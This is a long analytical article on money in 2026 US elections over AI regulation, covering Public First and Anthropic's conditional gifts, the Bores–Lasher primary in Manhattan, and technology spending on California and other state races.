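Donors who want stronger AI rules also had an earlier failed campaign to learn from. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried to win a US House seat in Oregon for Carrick Flynn, a little-known first-time candidate. Both men were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good and ranks pandemics and AI among the gravest dangers. Flynn campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics, so the spending was not aimed at AI rules, but several donors behind the AI safety campaigns of 2026 came from the same movement.

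### Bankman-Fried's bet on Carrick Flynn

Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Bankman-Fried funded almost alone, spent $11.4 million on the Democratic primary in Oregon's new 6th district, according to Willamette Week (2022). About $940,000 of that paid for attacks on state representative Andrea Salinas, one of Flynn's rivals. By late April, no other congressional candidate had attracted half as much outside spending as Flynn, according to the state's public broadcaster, OPB (2022).

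More of Bankman-Fried's money reached the race through other groups, which voters learned only after the primary. House Majority PAC, which normally helps Democrats beat Republicans, bought about $1 million of advertising for Flynn. Salon (2022) reported that six of the nine Democratic candidates condemned the purchase in a joint statement. Bankman-Fried had given House Majority PAC $6 million shortly before it entered the race. Another group, Justice Unites Us, existed to support Asian Americans in politics, but its only spending at that point was $846,000 for Flynn, who is white. Willamette Week traced that money to Protect Our Future.

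Flynn lost to Salinas. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don't always win elections* concluded that wealth cannot guarantee political success, which is true but doesn't explain much. Peter Thiel spent a similar amount on JD Vance that spring, and the early money helped, but Vance also had a bestselling book and Donald Trump's endorsement. Flynn had little besides the advertising, which gave his rivals something to unite against. FTX collapsed that November and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so the movement lost its largest political donor and some of its reputation.

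### How Public First works

Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 in response to Leading the Future. Its main organization is Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It also has three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC spends on Democratic candidates, Defending Our Values PAC spends on Republicans, and the third, also called Public First, collects money and passes it to the other two.

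The network has four main policy aims. It wants export controls on AI chips, rules on the most immediate dangers (AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks), and openness from the developers of the most powerful models about how they manage risks. It also opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson told CNBC (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026) that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". On preemption, the network and its rival, Leading the Future, mostly disagree about how much a federal law must contain before it may replace state laws.

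Public First Action announced on June 30, 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Its organizers credited a backlash against pro-AI super PACs. The nonprofit does not file a list of donors with the FEC, so outsiders cannot check its announced total against filings. They could do so for Leading the Future, whose announced totals were well above those in its filings.

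### Anthropic's gifts and the condition on them

Anthropic announced on February 12, 2026 that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. Most news outlets took this for campaign money, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit corrected them for two months. In April an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred the money from use in federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

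Anthropic disclosed the condition only after Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, asked whether the gift was legal. Federal contractors may not donate to parties, committees or candidates for federal office, and the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 (Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*). The ban does not apply to employees who donate their own money.

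On July 21 Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. This time it stated the condition publicly and in broader terms. The group cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic (2026)).

This condition may matter less than it seems, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a nonprofit plans to spend $40 million on public education and $25 million on elections. If one donor pays for the education, the other donors' money can all go to elections, and the nonprofit spends the same amounts as it would have without the condition. The condition changes the nonprofit's spending only if it would otherwise have spent less than $40 million on education.

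It could also make more election spending possible. Politics may not be the primary activity of a nonprofit of this kind, which lawyers usually take to mean that political spending must stay below half of the total. Public First Action had raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June, which alone would allow about $30 million in political spending. If Anthropic's $40 million goes to education, the limit rises to about $50 million. Public First Action did not need the higher limit in 2026, since it had passed about $24 million to its super PACs by the end of September.

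The line between education and electioneering is also thin. Early in 2026, Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and urging viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer pointed out that such an advertisement may not count as political activity, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. Nobody outside the group knows whose money paid for it. (Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer too.)

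Anthropic responds that it gave the money exclusively for the nonprofit's education and policy work. That restriction addresses the legal question about contractors, but it can't address the economic one, because no donor can control how a nonprofit uses the other donations that a gift frees up.

The two months of confusion probably helped Public First. Politicians thought a very rich company would defend them, and Transformer suggested this gave them cover to support regulation without anyone having to spend the money. When the condition became public, Transformer wondered whether the network was "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". The worry proved unfounded because other donors gave plenty of money.

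### Who paid for the advertising

The table uses Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC filings. It covers money raised up to September 30, 2026, and spending on candidates up to early December.

| Super PAC | Raised | From the nonprofit | From the Public First super PAC | Spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $4.1 million | $18.5 million |
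| Defending Our Values | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $0.3 million | $7.9 million |
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | – | $0 |

Excluding transfers among themselves, the three had raised about $29.7 million, 82% of it from the nonprofit. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, people whose names are not public paid for most of the network's election advertising. These donors could be hundreds of researchers or a handful of billionaires. Carson said only that they include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

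The named donors gave the super PACs a little over $4 million directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million in May. Five other Anthropic employees gave the Public First super PAC a total of about $2.15 million, almost half of it from the engineer Peter Lofgren. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000.

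In April, when the nonprofit had passed along $5.5 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it ironic that a group whose leading cause is transparency was hiding its donors. Cohen replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard", which is true of Washington in general. But Leading the Future is more transparent. It also has an arm that doesn't disclose its donors, Build American AI, but its super PACs name the donors who pay for its election advertisements.

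Amodei's $1 million and the Brockmans' $25 million are personal donations, so comparing them leaves out what Anthropic itself gave. According to Transformer's *Anthropic*, the company gave $40 million to AI-related political groups and candidates, and its employees gave another $5.3 million. OpenAI says it gave nothing to any super PAC. Citation Needed's *Public First* overstates Anthropic's role by calling it the network's chief funder. Anthropic was the chief funder among publicly known donors, but by the nonprofit's own figures, most of the money came from others.

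### Which candidates the network backed

Public First Action said it would work with politicians of any party who shared its four aims. Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but the network entered 14 and spent more than half of the money on one of them.

| Candidate | Party | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (New York) | Democrat | For | $15.0 million |
| Valerie Foushee (North Carolina) | Democrat | For | $1.6 million |
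| Carlos De La Cruz (Texas) | Republican | For | $1.5 million |
| Celeste Maloy (Utah) | Republican | For | $1.0 million |
| Rhett Marques (Alabama) | Republican | For | $960,000 |
| Alexandra Mealer (Texas) | Republican | For | $905,000 |
| Scott Singer (Florida) | Republican | For | $857,000 |
| Kevin Hern (Oklahoma, Senate) | Republican | For | $808,000 |
| John Cowan | Republican | For | $759,000 |
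| Daniel Franzese (Florida) | Republican | Against | $740,000 |
| Gabe Evans (Colorado) | Republican | Against | $599,000 |
| Brian Poindexter (Ohio) | Democrat | For | $570,000 |

The network spent less than $400,000 on each of four others, including Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The Republican figures come from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, meets the test. The network spent more on him than Bankman-Fried had spent on Flynn, and Bores, like Flynn, lost in a crowded Democratic primary.

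The test is harder to see in the group's support for some Republicans. One critic who replied to Transformer's article accused the group of "funding MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against moderate Republicans, and of alienating possible allies on the left by entering divisive primaries. The network may have had a practical reason to accept weaker commitments. A law regulating AI developers will need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans. A group that funded only Democrats would also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. About 30% of the network's spending went through its Republican arm. Leading the Future made a similar compromise when it endorsed Yvette Clarke, a Democrat.

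### Larsen, the tech workers and the populists

The broader group of safety-aligned donors is varied. Chris Larsen, a billionaire who co-founded the payments company Ripple, launched a super PAC called You Can Push Back and spent $3.3 million supporting Bores, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Ripple was also one of the main funders of Fairshake, whose method Leading the Future copied, and Larsen is now funding some of the opposition to Leading the Future.

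Dream NYC, another super PAC supporting Bores, raised money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. All $790,000 from Anthropic employees came from one researcher, Daniel Ziegler. A government accountability group said that Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

Some of these donors gave because of what they had seen Fairshake do. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he did not want a repeat of 2024. He worried that politicians might keep quiet for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". Cohen gave a similar reason. A threat meant to silence candidates can therefore also raise money for them.

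Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026, days before the New York primary. Its money comes from technology workers, unions and parents. It started with about $5 million and hoped for $15 million (The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026)). By October, its super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million. The group tries to make AI industry money so unpopular that candidates refuse it, and it attacks people who benefit from that money, whereas Public First recruits allies in both parties.

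One of its targets was Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat from California. The political committee of Hispanic Democrats in Congress defended him, and other Democrats warned that Guardrails' approach could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

Tomorrow Together also prefers to attack the candidates it opposes. Its leaders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. According to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the group supports candidates who want rules for AI and data centers, and it spent against six Republicans in 2026. Gage calls Tomorrow Together and Guardrails "AI populists" because they worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. Public First's donors tend to worry that the technology could cause a catastrophe no matter who controls it. A law on biological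 weapons risk would satisfy many of them but do little for a populist angry about jobs or power bills.

Curi reported in October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the election. Three days after the vote, Gage's guide listed $44.4 million in super PAC spending by the safety and populist groups, against $27.9 million by Leading the Future's side. The $27.9 million figure looks low, because CNBC had already counted more than $24 million from Leading the Future by the end of June, and Stan cites a report of about $10 million more in the general election. Even at $34 million, the pro-AI side spent less on candidates than its opponents did. The common picture of a small safety movement facing an overwhelming industry fits early 2026 better than the year as a whole.

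### Alliance for a Better Future

Gage describes Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI conservative ally of Leading the Future. Trackers often list it only as an AI group, and its name doesn't make its position on AI rules clear. It spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates: Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa.

Those choices are weak evidence of what the group wants from an AI law. Any Republican group would have wanted to win the same three seats, and none of the three candidates was known mainly for a position on AI. Gage's label is reasonable for now, since the group supported only Republicans while the party's leaders in Congress were pushing for preemption. But Defending Our Values also supports only Republicans, and it is on the safety side. A public position from the group on preemption, or on any duty for developers, would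 be much better evidence than its list of candidates.

### Does Anthropic want rules that burden its rivals?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Vance made the same charge against AI companies in general in his "Trojan horse" remark.

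*The $43 Billion Machine*, from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic as a single pipeline of money for left-of-center causes and for regulation aimed at the Trump administration. Only $5.9 billion of the $43 billion has been spent, and the rest is public commitments. The claim about partisanship also fits Public First badly, because the group has spent money on Republicans.

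The charge of commercial self-interest deserves more attention because compliance costs can favor large companies over small ones. A hypothetical rule that costs every developer $20 million a year for testing and paperwork would take 0.2% of the revenue of a $10 billion company and half that of a startup with $40 million in revenue. The startup would probably close or sell itself to the larger company, which might then gain more from the reduced competition than it pays to comply.

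Anthropic replied to this in February, when it announced the first gift. It said that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models (Anthropic). That limit would exempt the startup in the example above, but companies that have just grown large enough to be covered would still have to build a compliance staff, which Anthropic already has.

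Anthropic's proposals also differ a good deal in who would pay for them. The left column below comes from its July announcement, and the rest is a judgment about likely effects.

| Proposal | Who bears the cost | What Anthropic could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, outside evaluation and public reports for the riskiest models | Anthropic and a few rivals | A little, if rivals are less prepared |
| Government power to slow or block dangerous models | The same companies | Depends on whose model the government blocks |
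| Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Chinese developers and US chip sellers | Weaker foreign competition |
| Curbs on "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on a rival's output | Companies that copy leading models | Direct protection of its product |

The last two would help Anthropic commercially, and its national security arguments would look the same whether or not it was acting out of self-interest. The power to block a model is harder to explain as self-interest, because Anthropic makes some of the most capable models and would be among the first companies affected. Still, Anthropic gives up nothing by announcing support for such a power before a bill contains it.

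Better evidence would come from cases where safety and profit conflict. For example, Anthropic might back a bill that would delay its own release but not a competitor's, or privately ask legislators to remove a duty that it praises in public. Its record on SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, is ambiguous. It asked for changes that narrowed the bill, got many of them, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. A company might do that because it wanted a workable law, or because it wanted a weaker law that it could take credit for. Federal lobbying reports show that Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in a year, to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, but they would not settle the question because companies do not have to report which changes they asked for.

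The donors' jobs are some evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Cohen works at a university, and Woolverton works for one of Anthropic's main competitors. Employees of OpenAI also gave to safety groups while their company's president was funding the other side. People who would lose from a law that favored Anthropic are unlikely to pay for one for that reason. This is little evidence of why Anthropic itself gives, though, and many of its employees own shares in it, so unlike the other donors they could gain from such a law.

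## The New York primary both sides paid for

Each of the two AI networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate, Leading the Future to defeat him and Public First to elect him. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was running for the Manhattan US House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up after more than 30 years. *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) reports that the 12th District has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans, so the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 in effect chose its next representative. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member who supported strong AI rules.

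### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores worked for the data company Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and won his Assembly seat in 2022. He then co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. He meant it to prevent disasters that kill more than a hundred people or cause a billion dollars in damage, and his version required large developers to run safety checks and publish the results, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

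Leading the Future listed New York among its first four states when it launched. Nadler announced his retirement a month later, and Bores entered the race for his seat. The district is full of journalists and public figures, so politicians around the country would notice a fight there. In November 2025 the network named Bores as its first target.

It spent nothing against Lasher, although he co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The choice makes more sense as punishment for leading the effort, since a group that mainly wanted to keep supporters of state AI laws out of Congress would have opposed both men.

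### What the advertisements said

The first advertisement, in December 2025, attacked Bores's AI bill, claiming it would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, crush innovation and cost New York jobs. It also showed Sam Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit and asked whether he and Bores were the right people to shape AI safety for children. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said he wanted to present Bores as an outlier who came from the "doomer" circles around effective altruism.

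The second advertisement came six weeks later and accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology that Palantir supplied to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE raids and a fatal shooting by ICE agents in Minnesota were leading the news at the time. Bores replied that he had never worked on the ICE contract and had quit Palantir over it. He sent Leading the Future a cease-and-desist letter, which did not stop the group. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's donors, co-founded Palantir.

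In January, City & State (2026) reported that the network's Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent almost $120,000 on the AI advertisement and $326,000 on the immigration one. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a small advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, thinks the two worked together. He thinks other politicians learned from the first why Bores was a target, and from the second how unpleasant it was to be one. Vlasto said that the Palantir issue would be "potent" in a Democratic primary, and that the group runs whatever campaign is most effective.

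Public First entered the race on February 19 with $450,000, when its rival had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In its first advertisement, the group said that "right-wing billionaires" thought they could buy the seat, and it praised Bores for standing up to them. Both sides were appealing to Manhattan Democrats' dislike of the Trump administration.

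### The polls and the publicity

In early March each network gave a poll to Transformer, which published both polls in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. The last column shows the June result, from Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

| Candidate | Public First's poll | Leading the Future's poll | Result |
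|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 10% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | Under 10% |

Schlossberg is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, and Conway is a lawyer known for criticizing Trump. A poll for Conway's campaign also put Schlossberg first and Bores on 11%. This supports Leading the Future's numbers, but groups tend to publish only the polls that help them. Bettors in prediction markets already gave Lasher a large lead.

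Bores made the attacks the center of his campaign. He told a workshop in Washington that when Leading the Future announced it would spend millions against him for wanting to regulate AI, he forwarded the message to his constituents. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) presented the race as a test of whether the public would have any say in how AI develops. Nguyen (2026) thought the network had turned an obscure Assembly member into the face of AI safety regulation by trying to destroy him.

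The attention also brought donations to Bores's campaign. In the last three months of 2025, he raised about $420,000 from people linked to AI safety groups and $364,000 from employees of the major AI companies. In early June, Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* listed $186,000 from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from Google employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees.

By June, Lasher was also criticizing the spending in support of Bores. At a debate, he said that Bores "only wants to tell you half the story" and that Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were spending heavily to elect him, according to Fortune (2026). The billionaire was Chris Larsen. The claim about Anthropic was less accurate, because the company had barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gift on federal elections.

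### What the race cost

Leading the Future outspent Public First for most of the campaign, until Public First spent heavily at the end. The table shows each network's running total. Think Big's February figure comes from the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), which super PACs use to report large purchases quickly. The June figures come from later FEC filings by Think Big and from filings by Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm. The March and final figures come from Transformer; the final ones are in *Think Big* (2026) and *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026).

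| Date | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.2 million | $0 |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| June 9–11 | $6.6 million | $3.9 million |
| Final total | $8.2 million | $15.0 million |

Larsen's super PAC added $3.3 million for Bores, and Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance added smaller sums. That brings the total on his side to about $19 million, close to the $19.4 million reported in The Verge (2026). Adding Think Big's money gives about $27 million, the figure in Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Campbell and Wuthmann's figure of more than $39 million covers all outside spending, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg to a super PAC supporting Lasher.

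Sledge reported $21.3 million for the two networks alone, about $1.9 million less than Transformer's figures for them. Repeated entries may explain the gap. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists four purchases of $294,142 in digital advertising by Jobs and Democracy PAC on June 15, and several other amounts recur on the same day. Counting each repeated amount once would remove about $2.1 million and lower Public First's total to about $13 million. The committee may instead have bought several equal blocks of advertising, in which case $15 million is right.

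About 90,000 people voted in the district's 2022 Democratic primary. If turnout was the same in 2026, AI groups spent about $300 per vote cast, Bores's supporters spent about $600 per vote he received, and Bloomberg spent about $285 per vote Lasher received. If 120,000 people voted, each figure would be a quarter lower.

### Lasher's victory

Lasher beat Bores by about four points. He told his supporters he had a message for the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat: "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He also promised to pursue AI rules much like those Bores wanted, Rogelberg reported.

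Leading the Future defeated Bores, the main author of the RAISE Act, but the nomination went to Lasher, one of the act's co-sponsors. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could argue the group should have backed Bores. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Lasher supports a data center moratorium, which could hurt the industry more than safety reports would, and Bores does not.

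### How much the money mattered

City & State (2026) named OpenAI among the night's winners, though the company had paid for none of the advertising. The attack may have worked. Bores would have tied Lasher if about 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to him, which is 1,800 people if 90,000 voted. Eight million dollars of advertising, much of it linking him, a Democrat, to ICE, could have lost him that many votes.

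Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, argues that the attack backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Bores did gain support, but that is weak evidence of a backlash. In Leading the Future's March poll, the four leading candidates had only 53% between them, so nearly half of voters were undecided or supported someone else, and any candidate who stayed in contention was going to gain. Lasher went from 6% to 39% in the same period without help from either network.

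A better assessment of the decision to attack includes the money it provoked. Public First existed to oppose Leading the Future, and its first advertisement for Bores was about the people attacking him. Without the attack, Bores, a little-known Assembly member, would probably have received only a small part of that $19 million. He might have done better if Leading the Future had stopped advertising in May, but he would probably have done worse if it had never named him.

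Public First and its allies spent more than twice as much as their opponents, but Bores still lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that they had wanted to be able to say they elected a champion of AI regulation. Late spending may be part of the reason Bores lost. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about three-quarters of its money after June 9, and early voting began on June 13. By then voters had seen six months of attacks, and many had probably made up their minds. The money may still have helped Bores, but nobody knows how he would have done with only his own campaign to answer the attacks.

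Lasher's local support probably mattered more than either network. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him, and he had worked for both. He represents the Upper West Side, Nadler's political base, while Bores represents the East Side and part of Midtown. Betting markets favored Lasher in March, when the two networks had spent only about a tenth of their eventual total.

But Lasher had money behind him as well as endorsements. Bloomberg's $10 million was more than Leading the Future spent, and Bloomberg is arguably a technology billionaire himself, since he made his fortune selling computer terminals that supply financial data. Local support doesn't explain why Bores finished 25 points ahead of Schlossberg, who had a famous name and had led two of the three March polls. The advertising and publicity probably explain part of that gap, and they seem to have helped make it a two-person race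 between Lasher and Bores. Lasher, who had the stronger local backing, then won.

### What lawmakers and the networks learned

State legislators who work on technology were following the race closely. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, belongs to a group of about 20 who stay in touch. She said early in 2026 that the pressure had made them want to help one another, but also that "it's terrifying".

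The outcome is mixed evidence of how much an industry attack hurts a candidate. Bores lost after an industry group spent $8 million against him over one state law. But he also became nationally known and came close to winning, and his opponents' spending drew more than twice as much in his defense. Lasher's win shows that a candidate can support the same rules without becoming a target, as long as someone else is leading the fight. If fewer politicians are willing to lead, fewer laws will be written, which would still suit the industry.

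The next target may not get a rescue like the one Bores had. Public First had months to prepare, and the race was in one of the most visible districts in the country. A state senator in Vermont would be much cheaper to attack and might get little help.

Leading the Future's election-night statement did not mention Bores by name and expressed support for "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on this scale. Of the 17 candidates Think Big has spent money on so far, Bores is the only one it opposed, and he accounts for 43% of that spending. The day after the primary, the network's Republican arm spent about $616,000 supporting Jay Feely, a House candidate in Arizona.

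Sledge suggests this one race may have pushed the AI industry to take a less public role. The race probably contributed, but Greg Brockman had stopped giving before the vote, and public anger about data centers was growing anyway.

Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money AI safety supporters could raise. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Carson has a point about the fundraising. He also credited his network with making OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future, but pressure from OpenAI's own employees is a more direct explanation.

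Carson said he would welcome another fight like this one and named Colorado, where the Democrat Manny Rutinel was running for Congress on a promise to regulate AI. Jobs and Democracy PAC later spent about $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, which was about 4% of what it had spent on Bores. By the end of September it had $670,000 left.

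## State races and ballot measures

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so most AI rules that companies must follow are state laws. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that states have led on AI regulation for three years while Trump has pressed Congress to override them. Until Congress preempts state AI laws, donors on either side of the debate have to win in state capitols.

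California draws the most money. Route Fifty (2026) reported that legislators there have considered more than 50 AI bills since December 2024. Democrats hold a supermajority, so the bills have a real chance of passing.

State races also cost less than federal ones. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that outside groups had spent more than $128 million on California's legislative races by October 29, up from $74.2 million in 2022. That was a record, but it averages about $1.3 million for each of the 100 seats. Texas PAC received $158 million from the Senate Leadership Fund for a single US Senate race. An individual can give a California legislative candidate only $5,900 per election, which is one reason the large sums go to independent groups.

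Ballot measures let voters decide a question directly, with no candidate or party label. In 1981 the Supreme Court struck down a city's cap on contributions to ballot measure campaigns, largely because a measure has no officeholder for a donor to corrupt. In states that allow citizens' initiatives, a donor can also pay for drafting a law and collecting the signatures needed to put it on the ballot.

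### Meta's state committees

Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025 to elect state candidates from both parties who would resist technology bills the company considers badly written, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Republican operative Brian Baker and a Democratic consulting firm run it. Meta later listed three more committees. The first amounts below come from Anastasakos (2026), *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, and those for the two party committees come from ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*.

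| Committee | Whom it supports | Money |
|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | State candidates of both parties | $45 million from Meta, $22 million of it refunded |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (META) California | California candidates | $20 million from Meta, $3 million of it refunded |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans | Received $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million, January–March 2026 |
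| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats | Received $2.75 million and spent $0.69 million, January–March 2026 |

The two party committees probably got their money from the American Technology Excellence Project. ProPublica shows that the Project gave $6 million to political organizations of this kind, close to the $5.5 million the two committees received. If so, adding up all four rows would count some dollars twice. The party committees report to the Internal Revenue Service rather than the FEC, so federal totals of AI election spending leave them out.

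Meta's first spending went to Texas and Illinois, according to the news aggregator Particle News. In July and August 2026 the committees returned $25 million to Meta, reducing its commitment from $65 million to $40 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. They came soon after Greg Brockman stopped giving to Leading the Future and Alex Bores's race ended, but no public evidence links Meta's decision to either event.

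This money comes from Meta, not from Mark Zuckerberg personally, but he has more control over the company than most chief executives have over theirs. He owns less than a sixth of the shares, but most of his carry ten votes each, giving him around 60% of the votes. Meta says that its executives' personal political preferences do not influence its political contributions, and that a committee of independent directors oversees its contributions policy. Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect or remove those directors. However, he may never have discussed a state race with them, and given its business, Meta would probably oppose many AI bills under any chief executive.

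### California's legislature

Two groups dominated the technology industry's spending on state legislative races. Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire who had supported Bores, and the venture capitalist Tim Draper were the main funders of Grow California, which spent $24 million. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. The two groups made 30% of all independent expenditures on these races, and nearly all their candidates won, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026).

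Most of those wins came in safe Democratic districts, as KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reported. California puts all candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to November, whatever their party, so money in such a district can decide which kind of Democrat wins. At least nine business-backed Democrats are going to the legislature, many of them after beating more progressive, union-backed opponents.

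The race in Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties, offers some of the better evidence that money changed a result. Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party and Bernie Sanders, led Mark Pulido, a city councilmember, by a wide margin in her campaign's own April polling. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million in under two months attacking her and promoting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores in a race for Congress. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido advanced and Briceño did not. A losing candidate's private polls are not ideal evidence, but the party had also backed Briceño, and Pulido's own campaign spent only $600,000.

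Jackie Elward, another progressive with union support, won her Assembly race north of San Francisco even though a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting her Democratic opponent. She made the billionaires' money a central part of her campaign. That may have worked because voters had until November to hear about it, whereas Briceño had less than two months.

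Not all of the industry's spending, at least $50 million in total, was pro-AI. Airbnb, Uber and the crypto industry have their own reasons to care who sits in the legislature. Larsen wanted moderate Democrats in Sacramento and an author of AI safety law in Congress. Google and Meta have a clearer interest in AI rules, because both have lobbied on them, but a business-friendly Democrat who owes nothing to either company might vote the way they want anyway.

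### Races for governor

Technology donors' favorite for governor of California was Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose and a former technology executive, according to Fortune (2026). Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Joe Lonsdale of Palantir and David Baszucki of the games company Roblox each gave him the maximum of $78,400, according to Bloomberg Government's *Brin Backs Silicon Valley Mayor for California Governor* (2026). Other donors put millions into outside advertising, including a Super Bowl ad.

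Xavier Becerra became the Democratic nominee instead of Mahan, and Meta's California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Becerra. Mahan opposed the proposed billionaire tax, which is at least as likely to explain his donors' support as anything he might have done about AI.

*The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, by the Phoenix Project, a group critical of technology money, offers an explanation for this record of losing statewide and winning locally. A million dollars makes little difference in a race for governor but can transform a local one, where donors can also back a well-known community figure without drawing attention to themselves.

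In Florida, the pro-AI network Leading the Future supported Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican endorsed by Trump, for governor. The incumbent, Ron DeSantis, wanted the state to regulate AI despite Trump's opposition, and term limits kept him from running again. The network sent $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026, probably for that race. A governor can veto an AI bill, as Gavin Newsom did with SB 1047 in California, so one governor may be worth more to the industry than several legislators. Trump's endorsement had already made Donalds the favorite for the nomination, so the money looks more like an attempt to win his goodwill than to change the result.

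### The chatbot measure that voters never saw

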